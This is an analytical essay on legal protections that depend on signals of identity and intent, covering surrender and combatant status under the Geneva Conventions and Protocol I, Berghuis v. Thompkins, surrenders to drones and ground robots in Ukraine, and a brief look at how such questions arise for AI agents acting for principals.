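# Legal protection that depends on signalling identity and intent, from soldiers and ships to AI agents

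## How legal protection can depend on a signal

Some legal protections depend on a signal. The person who wants the protection must show others who he is or what he intends to do before they owe it to him, or before they can reasonably be expected to honour it. A soldier who wants to stop fighting must make that plain to the enemy. A ship shows its nationality by its flag. In the United States, a suspect who wants the police to stop questioning him must tell them so. These rules come from separate fields of law that lawyers seldom study together, but they share a structure. One party gives a signal, a receiver must perceive it and act on it, and a rule determines who bears the consequences if the signal is missing, false or misread.

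The extent to which legal protection depends on a signal varies. Suppose two soldiers are on the losing side of a firefight. One drops his rifle and raises his hands, while the other lies unconscious from a wound. The enemy may not shoot either of them. The first soldier is protected because of his gesture. He was a lawful target a few seconds earlier, and would still be one if he had kept hold of his rifle. The law protects the unconscious soldier even though he cannot make any gesture.

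Both men are *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight". Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, a person has that status if he is in the enemy's power, if he clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or if wounds or sickness have left him unable to defend himself. He keeps it only while he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. A person can express surrender by raising his hands, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for such treaties, also lists throwing away weapons and raising a white flag.

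The unconscious man's protection still depends on someone noticing his state. Article 41 forbids attacking a person whom the attacker recognises, or in the circumstances should recognise, as hors de combat. Blood and stillness may be enough for the attacker to recognise this, but they are evidence rather than a signal, because a signal is something a party does or displays to inform someone else.

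### The treaties

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs conduct in war and binds both sides, whoever started the fighting. The Hague Regulations of 1907, an early code for war on land, cover matters such as who counts as a lawful fighter and how to use a flag of truce. According to Refworld, the UN refugee agency's legal database, the regulations are customary law and so bind even states that never joined the treaty. The Nuremberg tribunal took that view in 1946.

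The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect people in the enemy's hands or out of the fight: the wounded and sick on land, the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, prisoners of war, and civilians. Almost every state has joined them. Additional Protocol I, which has fewer members, supplements them for wars between states and adds detailed rules on attacks. The United States, for example, signed it but never ratified it.

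The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea governs the use of the oceans, mostly in peacetime. It gives a ship the nationality of the state whose flag the ship has a right to fly.

### Identity, intent and responsiveness

An identity signal is a sign of who or what an actor is, or who it acts for, such as a uniform, a ship's flag or the red cross on an ambulance. An intent signal is a sign of what an actor means to do or has stopped doing, such as raised hands. A soldier in uniform with his hands up gives both signals at once, identifying himself as an enemy and conveying that he is no longer a danger.

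Identity and intent need different kinds of checking. An authority can vouch for identity in advance and in writing. The ICRC's *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), an edition of the treaty with its annexes, specifies an identity card for permanent civilian medics. The card should carry the holder's name and date of birth, a photograph, a signature or thumbprint (or both), the stamp of the issuing authority, and dates of issue and expiry. No authority could certify an intention to surrender in this way, because even a sincere intention can change within minutes, and the only check on it is what the person does next. That is presumably why Article 41 withdraws protection from anyone who commits a hostile act or tries to escape.

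Responsiveness, meaning that an actor answers when addressed, is separate from identity and intent. Article 23 of the Protocol gives an example in its rules for medical vessels other than the hospital ships and rescue craft already covered by the Geneva Conventions. These vessels should carry the protective emblem. A surface warship that can enforce its command at once may order them to stop, move off or take a certain course, and they must obey. A clear refusal counts as an act harmful to the enemy, and a medical ship can lose its protection for such an act. A ship that has identified itself truthfully and has entirely peaceful intentions can therefore still put its protection at risk by ignoring an order.

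The receiver of a signal can also have duties. If a medical aircraft strays over enemy-held territory without the prior agreement that the Protocol requires, the crew must make every effort to identify the aircraft. Once the enemy has recognised it, they must make all reasonable efforts to order it down or to protect their interests by other means, and must give the crew time to comply before attacking. A uniform or flag places no such duty on the receiver, because it works without any exchange. Responsiveness requires an exchange, which the receiver usually starts.

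### Signals that create a status and signals that reveal one

The two soldiers illustrate two kinds of signal. A status-creating signal is necessary for a legal status or protection to arise, while a status-revealing signal makes visible a protection that exists without it.

Some signals create a protected status, while others only show that someone already has it. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the protection would apply if the receiver learned the underlying facts without the signal. Suppose an unhurt soldier has decided to surrender but has not shown it, and the enemy learns of his decision from an intercepted letter. On the wording of Article 41, he is still a lawful target because he has not expressed his intention, so his signal would have created the status. Now suppose an army doctor is not wearing an armband, but an enemy sniper recognises him from before the war. The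 sniper may not shoot, because the doctor is already protected and the armband would only have identified him.

The treaty texts support this reading of the emblem. Annex I to the Protocol, which regulates the markings, provides in the ICRC edition that its rules "do not in and of themselves establish the right to protection". That right comes from the Conventions and the Protocol. Chatham House, a London international affairs institute, likewise concludes in its guidance on medical care in war that nobody has to use the emblem and that medical personnel and objects keep their protection without it.

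Status-revealing signals are no less important. Article 23 states that the protection of medical ships "can only be effective" if others can identify them. An unmarked doctor has the same rights as a marked one but is less likely to survive, and a gunner who could not have known what he was firing at will rarely have committed a crime. A status-revealing signal therefore shifts the risk of honest error without changing the underlying right. The Protocol's rule on medical aircraft near the front line comes close to stating this. Without an agreement between the two sides, they fly "at their own risk", but the enemy must respect them once he has recognised them.

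### A harder case: the right to remain silent

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Berghuis v. Thompkins* (2010) complicates the distinction, because the right to remain silent seems like one nobody should have to announce. *Miranda v. Arizona* (1966) requires police to warn a suspect in custody, before they question him, that he may stay silent, that his words can be used against him in court, and that he may have a lawyer. If he invokes the right to silence or to a lawyer, the questioning must stop.

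Two police officers questioned Van Chester Thompkins for about three hours over a fatal shooting outside a shopping mall in Southfield, Michigan. They gave him written warnings about his rights and asked him to read one aloud, which he did. It stated that he could use his rights at any time before or during questioning. He declined to sign the form, and then said little beyond an occasional "yeah", "no" or "I don't know". After some two hours and 45 minutes, one officer asked whether he prayed to God to forgive him for the shooting, and Thompkins answered "Yes". The prosecution used the answer at trial. The jury convicted him of murder, and he was sentenced to life in prison without parole.

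The justices held, by five votes to four, that Thompkins's silence had not invoked his right to silence. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, relied on *Davis v. United States*, a 1994 case that required suspects to ask for a lawyer unambiguously. Invoking either right ends the questioning, so Kennedy saw no principled reason for two standards. He argued that requiring clear words gives courts an objective test and lets officers know when they must stop. If an ambiguous act were enough, officers would have to guess what the suspect meant and would lose a voluntary confession whenever they guessed wrong, which would harm the public interest in prosecuting crime. Suspects would gain little, he thought, because a suspect who has understood the warnings already has the main defence against pressure. Thompkins needed only to say that he wanted to remain silent or did not want to talk.

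Even if a suspect has not invoked his right to remain silent, the prosecution can use what he said only if it shows that he knowingly and voluntarily waived that right. The majority held that a suspect who has received and understood the warnings waives the right by making an uncoerced statement. It also held that the officers did not have to obtain a waiver before they began questioning him.

Justice Sotomayor, writing for the four dissenters, objected that a suspect must now speak to invoke his right to silence, and that nothing in the warnings tells him so. The warning about lawyers at least implies that he has to ask for one. She added that the suspect in *Davis* had expressly waived his rights before he made his unclear remark, whereas Thompkins never expressly waived his. Officers would not have to guess what a suspect wants, she argued, because they can ask, "Do you want to talk to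 us?" She also doubted that clear words are as easy to recognise as the majority supposed, and cited lower-court rulings, including one that found "I'm not going to talk about nothin'" ambiguous. Finally, she warned that the two holdings together let police question a silent suspect for hours in the hope of a single answer, and then use that answer as proof that he gave up his right.

The right to silence seems to contain two protections. The first is the freedom not to answer, which Thompkins had without giving any signal. If he had stayed silent for the full three hours, the officers would have had no answer to use. The second is the officers' duty to stop asking, which the suspect's signal creates, since the duty arises only when he invokes his right. The labels "status-creating" and "status-revealing" therefore apply to particular protections, and what people ordinarily call one right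 may need both labels.

The dissenters did not really deny this. They too looked for some indication from the suspect before the duty to stop arose. Their quarrel with the majority was over what can count as an indication and over who should lose when it is unclear. In Sotomayor's view, silence kept up long past the point where a man could still be making up his mind cannot reasonably mean anything else. That is close to the standard of Article 41, under which an attacker answers for what he should have recognised as well as for what he did. (She conceded that Thompkins had not been absolutely silent, and that his claim to have invoked the right was a difficult one under the deferential standard by which federal courts review state convictions. She would have ruled for him on waiver.)

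The dissent has the better argument on ambiguity. Kennedy's worry about guesswork is serious where the receiver must act at once and cannot ask, as with a soldier under fire. An officer in an interview room has time to ask, and risks only that the suspect will say no. The majority can still argue for the value of a rule that everyone can apply, but the lower-court rulings in Sotomayor's list suggest that judges were not applying it very predictably. Predictability also does not explain why the suspect needs clear words to gain the protection but can lose it with a one-word answer.

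### Five questions for any such rule

Rules as different as these become comparable if one puts the same five questions to each of them.

1. Who signals?
2. What is signalled?
3. Who must understand it?
4. What protection follows?
5. Who bears the loss when the signal is absent, false or missed?

The person who signals need not be the person the rule protects. Under Article 45 of the Protocol, a captured fighter is presumed to be a prisoner of war if he claims the status, if he appears to be entitled to it, or if the side he fought for claims it on his behalf. The receiver may also share responsibility for making sure a signal is understood. When two sides agree on a flight by a medical aircraft, each must quickly pass the details to the units concerned and instruct them on how the aircraft will identify itself.

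Most of the disagreement is about the last question. When an attacker cannot tell whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires him to treat that person as one, so someone who has given no clear sign gets the benefit of the doubt. *Berghuis* instead resolves doubt against the person who has given no clear sign. A false signal can amount to perfidy, which is harming an enemy by falsely inviting his trust in a protection that the law of armed conflict grants. If an attacker misses a signal, the Protocol makes the attack unlawful if he should have recognised that the person was hors de combat, but it is a grave breach, and so a war crime, only if he knew that the person was.

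| | Soldier who raises his hands | Unconscious soldier | Suspect in custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signals | The soldier | Nobody | The suspect |
| What is signalled | Intent to stop fighting | Nothing; his condition is the only evidence | A wish to end the questioning |
| Who must understand | The enemy facing him | The enemy facing him | The officers |
| Protection | Immunity from attack | Immunity from attack | Questioning must stop |
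| If the signal is absent | He remains a lawful target | He keeps his protection | Officers may go on asking; he may go on refusing |
| If it is false | Perfidy, if he shams in order to kill, injure or capture | Perfidy, on the same condition | No penalty; he may change his mind |
| If the receiver misses it | Unlawful attack if the enemy should have seen it | Unlawful attack if the enemy should have seen his condition | Later answers are inadmissible if his words were clear, usable if they were not |

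### Why the questions arise for AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, for example by sending messages or buying goods. Its provider is the company or person that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service.

When an agent books a table or fills in a form, the restaurant or website receives a request that may look exactly like one from a human customer. The receiver may want to know whether a machine sent the request and whom it acts for (identity), what the agent is about to do (intent), and whether it will stop when told to (responsiveness). The distinction between creating and revealing a status also applies to agents. A rule might let agents into a website only if they identify themselves, in which case the signal creates the permission. Or the agent might already have permission because its principal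 has an account there, and the signal would only help the website honour it.

The comparison with soldiers is loose in one respect. A soldier who raises his hands protects himself, whereas a rule that makes a machine disclose what it is mainly protects the human who reads its messages, and a right of access for identified agents mainly benefits their principals. Neither rule requires the agent to have interests of its own. But it is harder to decide who bears a loss, because a court can punish a soldier for a sham surrender but has no obvious way to punish software. If an agent gives a false signal or none, its principal, its provider or whoever relied on it has to bear the loss.

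## Combatant status and the duty to be distinguishable

During fighting, a uniform does little for a soldier except make him easier for the enemy to identify and shoot. It helps him legally if he is captured, because his claim to lawful combatant status depends partly on having been recognizable as a combatant.

### What combatant status gives and what it costs

Combatants have a legal right to fight in an international armed conflict, which normally means a war between states. They may kill enemy soldiers and blow up their depots without committing a crime, as long as they follow the law of armed conflict. A civilian who shot the same soldiers could face a murder charge. Mačák and Schmitt (2018) note in *Enemy-Controlled Battlespace* that in some situations combatants' immunity covers even an attack that is certain to harm civilians incidentally.

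A combatant who falls into enemy hands becomes a prisoner of war. His captors may not punish him for fighting, although a court may try him for war crimes. In return, according to the ICRC, his captors may hold him until active hostilities end.

The greater disadvantage of combatant status is that the enemy may attack a combatant at any time until he is hors de combat, even when he is not fighting. All members of the armed forces except medical and religious personnel are combatants, so a cook asleep in his barracks is a lawful target.

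Combatant status does not exist in civil wars. A government may prosecute captured rebels simply for fighting, however clearly they marked themselves, so a rebel in uniform takes on the risk of being seen without gaining immunity from prosecution.

### The four conditions

The modern test goes back to a conference in Brussels in 1874. Tsar Alexander II of Russia had proposed an agreement on the laws of war and, according to lagen.nu's *Brussels Declaration, 1874*, the delegates of 15 European states adopted his government's draft with minor changes. Not all the governments would accept it as binding, and they never ratified it. But later treaties took over its list of conditions. Article 9, in the text held by the Human Rights Library at the University of Minnesota, extends the rights and duties of war beyond armies to militias and volunteer corps on four conditions:

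1. they have a commander who is responsible for his subordinates;
2. they have a fixed distinctive emblem, recognisable at a distance;
3. they carry arms openly;
4. they follow the laws and customs of war.

The Hague Regulations of 1899 made this list binding, and the 1907 Regulations repeated it word for word. Article 4A(2) of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 kept the conditions for militias and volunteer corps outside the regular army. It expressly included organised resistance movements and required all such groups to belong to a party to the conflict. Strictly speaking, Article 4A lists who becomes a prisoner of war on capture, but lawyers also read it as defining combatants.

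The emblem and the openly carried weapon are signals, while the other two conditions concern organisation and conduct. The law has long made an exception for people who had no time to prepare an emblem. The Brussels text treated inhabitants of unoccupied territory as lawful fighters if they spontaneously took up arms as the enemy approached and respected the laws of war. The 1949 Convention keeps this exception but also requires them to carry their arms openly. So well before 1977, carrying a weapon openly could replace wearing a uniform, but only in an emergency.

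Courts disagree on whether the four conditions also bind regular soldiers. The text applies them only to irregular forces, and in 1949 a British military court in Hamburg held that regulars did not have to meet them. Other courts have held that regulars must meet them. Mačák and Schmitt report that they disagree with each other on the question.

### Article 44 and the fighter who cannot wear a sign

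Protocol I largely removed this problem for the states that joined it. Article 43 treats all organised forces as armed forces if they are under a command responsible to a party and have a disciplinary system that enforces the law. Article 44(3) requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians while they are engaged in an attack or in a military operation preparatory to one, but no longer at other times. George Aldrich, who led the American delegation at the negotiations, said that an irregular could be a baker by day and a soldier by night.

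The second sentence of Article 44(3) covers situations in which, "owing to the nature of the hostilities", an armed combatant cannot distinguish himself. He keeps his combatant status without any sign if he carries his arms openly both during each military engagement and while he is visible to the enemy in a deployment before an attack in which he is to take part.

States approved the article by 73 votes to one, with 21 abstentions, but almost immediately disagreed about its meaning. The delegate of Ivory Coast called it crystal clear, while Spain's found it sometimes contradictory. Many Western governments held that the exception applied only in occupied territory. Others added wars of national liberation, and a third group accepted no such limit. Mačák and Schmitt propose applying the exception only where the enemy controls the area so thoroughly that fighters who marked themselves would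 have no real chance of success. Gaining a military advantage from disguise would not be enough.

The details of the substitute signal are just as contested. *Unconventional Warfare Under Additional Protocol I* (Sleesman and Kingdon 2024), a study by two US Army lawyers, traces the dispute over "deployment". Egypt thought it meant the last moments, when fighters take up firing positions, while Britain thought it meant any movement towards the place of attack. Sleesman and Kingdon prefer a middle reading, under which it means the uninterrupted tactical movement from an assembly area to the objective. They also argue that modern surveillance has made the words "visible to the adversary" nearly irrelevant, because a fighter is now almost always visible to some camera or sensor. That seems right, but it exposes a weakness in the rule, because a sensor may detect a man without showing whether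 he has a rifle. Where farmers carry rifles, an openly carried one is also much weaker evidence than a uniform that someone is a fighter.

### What a fighter loses

Under Article 44(4), a combatant forfeits his right to be a prisoner of war if the enemy captures him while he is failing to meet the requirements in the second sentence of Article 44(3). He must still receive protections equivalent "in all respects" to those of a prisoner of war, including in how he is housed, fed and tried.

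He loses his immunity and, according to the ICRC's glossary, "can be tried for an act of war". If he killed an enemy soldier in an ambush, a prosecutor can charge him with murder, and he cannot argue in defence that he was a combatant. The equivalent protections govern how the captor tries and holds him, but they do not prevent the charge.

Forfeiture also depends on when the combatant is captured. Under Article 44(5), a combatant captured while neither attacking nor preparing to attack keeps his status despite what he did earlier. Spies and mercenaries fall under separate rules.

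| Circumstances of capture under Protocol I | Prisoner-of-war status | Can a court try him for the fighting itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither attacking nor preparing to, in civilian clothes | Keeps it | No |
| In an attack, wearing a distinctive sign | Keeps it | No |
| In an attack without a sign, unable to wear one, arms carried openly | Keeps it | No |
| In an attack without a sign, able to wear one, arms carried openly | Disputed | Disputed |
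| In an attack, without a sign and with arms hidden | Loses it, but receives equivalent protections | Yes |

The disputed row is unsettled because the text can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a fighter who could have worn a sign but didn't falls outside the exception, so he loses his immunity even if his rifle was in plain view. On a broader reading, a court may punish him for breaking the general duty, but he loses his immunity only if he also hid his weapons. Sleesman and Kingdon prefer the broader reading, which the drafting committee's report supports, though they admit that the text is extremely ambiguous and that they cannot predict how a court would rule. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which they quote, is closer to the strict reading on one point, since it treats a fighter who wrongly assumes that he is in an exceptional situation, and so wears no sign in combat,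 as liable to lose his status.

Customary law, which also binds states outside the Protocol, appears harsher. Rule 106 of the ICRC's study of that law, in the chapter *Combatants and Prisoner-of-War Status (Rules 106–108)* (2012), provides that combatants who fail to distinguish themselves during an attack or its preparation "do not have the right to prisoner-of-war status". The rule has no clause on equivalent protections. Some lawyers doubt the rule. Anthony Rogers, whom Mačák and Schmitt cite, held that under customary law someone who qualifies as a prisoner of war keeps that status even if he did not distinguish himself.

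The legal status of such a person is also disputed. The ICRC argues that he must be a civilian, because the treaties define civilians as everyone outside the listed categories of fighters. On this view, the captor may prosecute him, or detain him for imperative security reasons, under the Fourth Geneva Convention. Opponents place him in a third category, the "unlawful combatant", whom an enemy may attack until he surrenders and may detain without a judge's decision. They argue that a person who ignored the conditions for combatant status should not be treated better than one who met them. This argument has some intuitive appeal, but the Geneva Conventions contain no rules for a person who is neither combatant nor civilian, and a captor could use that gap to escape most of its obligations.

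The sign is partly a status-creating signal. An irregular group needs it to qualify under the 1949 Convention. Under the Protocol, membership of the armed forces creates the status, and the individual forfeits it by failing to signal when required. Few other violations have this effect. A combatant who hides his rifle before an ambush can lose prisoner-of-war status, but under Article 44(2) one who murders captives keeps it, though a court may convict him of murder.

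### Why civilians need no sign

The duty exists to protect the civilian population, according to the opening words of Article 44(3). The ICRC derives the duty from the idea that the only acceptable aim in war is to weaken the enemy's military potential, which requires each side to know who is part of that potential. Civilians need not declare or wear anything, because they are too numerous and varied for a marking rule to work, and many would not know that fighting was about to reach them.

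Leaving civilians unmarked works only if fighters mark themselves. If fighters dress like civilians, plain clothes no longer show that someone is a civilian, and nervous soldiers begin to shoot at people wearing them. The hidden fighter gains an advantage, while bystanders suffer most of the harm. The law therefore cannot let a fighter go unmarked just because he accepts the risk to himself.

When it is unclear whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 presumes that he is. Suppose soldiers on a roof see a man in ordinary clothes kneeling beside a road at dusk. He could be burying a mine or mending a pipe. They may not count his lack of a sign against him, and they must treat him as a civilian while the doubt lasts. If they then see him wiring a shell, the presumption no longer protects him, because a civilian loses protection from attack for as long as he takes a direct part in hostilities.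 Article 50 does not specify how much doubt is enough, and a soldier who thinks he is about to die will judge that differently from a court.

A captured fighter is presumed to be a prisoner of war until a competent court decides otherwise, according to the guide to protected persons by Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation. Like the presumption of civilian status before capture, this puts the burden of uncertainty on the force attacking or detaining the person.

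### Saboteurs, the Taliban and special forces

In June 1942 German submarines landed eight men on the coasts of New York and Florida to sabotage American industry. They came ashore in full or partial German uniform, buried it, and went inland in civilian clothes. The FBI arrested them before they destroyed anything. A military commission sentenced them to death, and six were executed. In *Ex parte Quirin* the Supreme Court upheld the commission's power to try them. The Court recognised a class of "unlawful belligerents" with no right to prisoner-of-war treatment, including combatants who do not wear fixed and distinctive emblems.

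*Quirin* treats fighting in disguise as an offence against the law of war. The ICRC considers that the law of armed conflict does not prohibit it but leaves domestic courts free to punish it. On that view, an American court could have tried the men for sabotage, and their clothes would have deprived them of a defence without being a separate crime. Protocol I might also have changed the result. The men were not attacking anything when the FBI found them, so a defence lawyer today could invoke Article 44(5), though the prosecution would reply that the whole mission was preparation for an attack.

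The decision on Taliban detainees involved the group's conduct as well as the individual's. In February 2002, President George W. Bush determined that the Geneva Conventions applied to the war with the Taliban but that no Taliban detainee was a prisoner of war. The White House explained that the Taliban had not effectively distinguished themselves from Afghan civilians and had not followed the laws of war. Neither the United States nor Afghanistan was then a party to Protocol I, so the detainees could not rely on Article 44(4) for equivalent protections.

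Whether the decision was right depends first on whether the four conditions apply to regular forces, which is unresolved. If the Taliban were Afghanistan's army, the plain wording of the Convention did not apply the conditions to them. If the conditions bind regular armies by implication, or if the Taliban were a militia, then the group's failure to mark itself cost all its members the status, even those who dressed distinctively. *Combatants*, an entry in Médecins Sans Frontières' Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, uses the American notion of the "unlawful combatant" to illustrate the risk of unjustified refusals of status. The procedure is the weakest part of the decision, because a single ruling for thousands of fighters assumed there was no doubt about their status. The Convention requires a tribunal where there is doubt, and whether fighters distinguished themselves is a question of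 fact that can vary between units and between men.

Special forces sometimes operate without uniforms, which is awkward for governments that insist on them. Some American special forces in Afghanistan wore local dress in 2001 and 2002. Sleesman and Kingdon, drawing on the military lawyer W. Hays Parks, describe a gap in the older law. A unit in less than full uniform broke no international rule so long as it avoided perfidy, which includes feigning civilian status in order to kill. But its members risked losing their immunity and facing trial under the enemy's domestic law, and commanders could choose to accept that risk. For states party to the Protocol, a commander whose soldiers fail to distinguish themselves when Article 44 requires it now breaks the law of war.

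In 1968 the Privy Council in London upheld the murder convictions of two Indonesian soldiers who had bombed an office building in Singapore in civilian clothes. It held that belonging to the armed forces was not enough to make them prisoners of war. Clothing can also determine whether reconnaissance counts as espionage. Under Article 46 of the Protocol, a soldier who gathers information in enemy territory is not a spy if he wears his own side's uniform, but one caught spying in disguise has no right to prisoner-of-war status.

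### The dispute over irregular fighters

The United States refused to ratify Protocol I in large part because of Article 44. President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that the article would give combatant status to irregulars who did not meet the traditional requirements, and would endanger the civilians they hid among. As the lawyer Geoffrey Corn explains the objection, a fighter used to earn prisoner-of-war status and immunity by making himself easier to attack, and the exception in Article 44 lets him have both while accepting less of that risk.

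Mačák and Schmitt reply that the objection misdescribes the choice, because where the exception applies, fighters cannot both mark themselves and keep fighting, and many will fight anyway. The law can either keep them under rules they can follow or treat them as criminals whatever they do. A guerrilla who faces execution for shooting a soldier has less to lose by also shooting a prisoner. Norway's delegate argued at the conference that fighters who benefited from the rule would have a reason to want the law applied, and that this would help civilians.

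The reply is persuasive about the rest of the law of war, such as the treatment of captives, but less so about distinction itself, because the exception rewards some concealment, which endangers civilians. It also rests on a prediction about how guerrillas behave. Mačák and Schmitt support this prediction with reasoning and delegates' statements, but give no examples of groups that behaved better because they had combatant status. The promise of that status can influence a fighter only if he expects his captors to honour it.

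Still, the stricter rule has the same evidential problem and creates a worse incentive. If a fighter loses his immunity as soon as he takes off his uniform, he has no legal reason to carry his rifle openly afterwards, whereas Article 44 gives him one. The exception is therefore defensible if courts read "cannot" as narrowly as Mačák and Schmitt propose. In practice, though, the fighter will be the first to decide whether he "cannot" distinguish himself, and he has every reason to read the word broadly.

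American interests have also shifted since 1977, when the United States feared that the Soviet Union and its allies would use Article 44 to legitimise communist insurgencies. Sleesman and Kingdon think the United States and its partners are now more likely to support partisans against an invader, in which case the article that kept the United States out of the Protocol could protect fighters on its own side.

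## Surrender to people and to machines

Prisoner-of-war status is useful only to a soldier who survives until capture. A soldier losing a firefight may depend for his survival on whether the enemy notices that he has given up. The rules on surrender developed when the enemy was a person, usually close enough to see raised hands. In Ukraine, soldiers have also surrendered to flying drones and armed ground robots.

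### Three ways out of the fight

Under Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a person becomes hors de combat by falling into the enemy's power (normally through capture), by being incapacitated, or by clearly expressing an intention to surrender. Of these, only surrender requires the person to give a signal.

Customary law has almost the same rule. Rule 47 of the ICRC's customary law study covers civil wars as well as wars between states, and adds shipwreck to the causes that can leave a person defenceless. It mentions only people who "are recognized" as hors de combat, while Article 41 also includes those whom the attacker should have recognised. Buchan (2018), in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, consistently applies the standard of what a reasonable combatant in the same circumstances would have noticed.

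The rule against killing people who surrender has both military and humanitarian reasons behind it. An army gains nothing by killing someone who has stopped fighting, and soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender have no reason to stop. Earlier armies often did not recognise this rule. Medieval knights had to spare other Christian knights who yielded, but did not have to spare common soldiers. The Hague Regulations forbid killing an enemy who has surrendered. They also forbid declaring "no quarter", which means that the attacker will leave no survivors.

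An attacker need not invite the enemy to surrender before attacking, however hopeless the enemy's position. As Buchan explains, combatants are legally presumed to be a threat until they show otherwise. The exception is a person who parachutes from an aircraft in distress. Nobody may attack him on the way down, and if he lands in enemy territory, the enemy must give him a reasonable chance to surrender unless he is plainly committing a hostile act. Human rights law may require more where a state already controls the area, such as attempting an arrest before using lethal force, but international courts have disagreed about this.

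### Buchan's three-stage test

The treaties do not list the gestures that count as surrender. Drawing on military manuals and past incidents, Buchan proposes three questions:

1. Did the person perform a positive act clearly showing that he no longer meant to fight?
2. Could the enemy reasonably have discerned the offer in the circumstances?
3. Did the person submit unconditionally to the enemy's authority?

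Laying down weapons and raising one's hands meets the first requirement almost everywhere. A soldier taken by surprise can surrender by raising his hands even if he is still carrying a weapon.

Countries disagree about what a white flag means. Military manuals from Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a sign of surrender, while American, Canadian and Ivorian manuals treat it as a request to talk. The British manual says that its only legal meaning is a request to talk, but that in practice it has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or small groups show it during a fight. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and a British lieutenant and two soldiers went forward to accept what they took to be a surrender. Enemy fire killed all three, and the shots may have come from other Argentines who had not seen the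 flag. An American military law handbook concludes that whoever raises the flag must be the one to come forward.

Buchan infers that waving a white flag is not a legally recognised way to surrender. That seems right for a flag flying over a trench full of soldiers, some of whom may still want to fight. The flag's legal status matters less when one man walks into the open with a flag and no rifle, because his conduct already makes his intent clear. Even an ambiguous flag gives an attacker a reason to look again, and Article 41 protects anyone the attacker should have recognised as surrendering.

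Retreat does not count as surrender, because retreating soldiers may intend to fight again. During the 1991 Gulf War, American forces kept attacking Iraqi troops who were plainly withdrawing near the border between Kuwait and Iraq. The US Defense Department answered critics by citing the 1950 retreat from the Chosin Reservoir in Korea, during which American and British troops defeated two Chinese armies despite being outnumbered four to one. The ICRC agrees that the law permits attacks on retreating forces.

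In another incident from the same war, American tanks fitted with plough blades broke through Iraqi defences, then turned and filled in the trenches, burying soldiers who had tried to surrender. An official American report argued that an offer of surrender must come when the enemy can receive it and act on it, and that a soldier who fights to the last possible moment takes a risk. Buchan accepts the general point but puts some of the burden on the attacker. Troops advancing fast at night may not be able to spot a surrender, but a commander who has the enemy pinned down may have to check for one with whatever binoculars or night-vision equipment is available, provided that this does not compromise his military objectives.

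The third requirement still applies after the gesture of surrender. A prisoner who refuses a reasonable order to kneel, lie down or stand still has not submitted, and state practice treats his refusal as a hostile act. During the Falklands War, the head of the British army's legal services advised that troops still under fire could stay where they were and order surrendering soldiers to come to them. The order would not have been reasonable if it had sent those soldiers into the crossfire. Surrender therefore requires communication in both directions, and the receiver needs some way to give instructions.

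### When the receiver cannot take prisoners

According to American military logs published by WikiLeaks in 2010, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq fired on a truck, then radioed that two insurgents had come out wanting to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them.

Some lawyers argue that an offer to surrender to an aircraft has no legal effect because the crew cannot take anyone into custody. The more common view is that the effect depends on the circumstances. William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, who teach at American military colleges, defend this view in *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023). They point out that ground troops have surrendered to aircraft.

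Buchan's second question is easy to answer in the Apache case, because the crew understood the signal well enough to report it. They only lacked a way to hold the men, but the rule forbids attacking people who have surrendered and, as Buchan notes, does not require anyone to detain them. The crew could have stayed and watched the men, or left. Leaving might have let two fighters go free, a real military disadvantage. But the American law of war manual, which Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte quote, does not allow forces to refuse a surrender merely because guarding the prisoners would be inconvenient.

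### Ukraine's drones and ground robots

Ukraine has set up a procedure for Russian soldiers to surrender to drones. Its "I Want to Live" project, run by the government body responsible for prisoners of war, lets them arrange a surrender by telephone, chatbot or Telegram. According to the project's instructional video, the soldier goes to an agreed place and waits for a small drone, then keeps it in sight and raises both hands. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge him, then flies it towards Ukrainian lines, and the soldier follows it until he meets Ukrainian troops. By early 2023 the defence ministry had reported 1.2 million inquiries since the previous September. It had also posted video of one soldier surrendering this way, but it was unclear how many others had done so.

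Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte compare the drone to a lone infantryman sent to escort a group of prisoners. In their view, a Russian soldier who arrives as instructed, raises his hands and follows the drone is under the operator's control and has surrendered. The drone need not be armed, since soldiers can surrender to an unarmed enemy medic. Ukraine's duties to feed, clothe and treat prisoners start once they have fallen into its power, so it might have to drop supplies to them if the walk back takes a long time. The operator's unit must also find some way to stop other Ukrainian units from shooting at them.

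A later surrender was not arranged in advance. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region without using infantry. Hubina (2025), in *Ground robots of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade force Russian troops to surrender*, reported this as the first surrender to ground robots in history. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* describes an attack by exploding aerial drones and ground robots carrying anti-tank mines. When another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign, which the Ukrainians saw through a drone. It read "We want to surrender", according to Gwara Media, a newsroom in Kharkiv. Aerial drones then guided the men to Ukrainian lines. Militarnyi counts two survivors, while the Kyiv Independent (2025) refers to "the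 remaining Russian soldiers". Both rely on the brigade's statement.

In a video from January 2026, released by the robot's manufacturer, DevDroid, three Russian soldiers walk up one at a time to a robot armed with a machine gun, take off their gear and lie down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the machine autonomous, but explains that it works under remote supervision and that its AI detects, locks onto and tracks targets. None of those functions involves recognising a surrender. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) likewise describes ground robots as mostly remote-controlled, with autonomy limited to specific tasks such as highlighting enemy positions.

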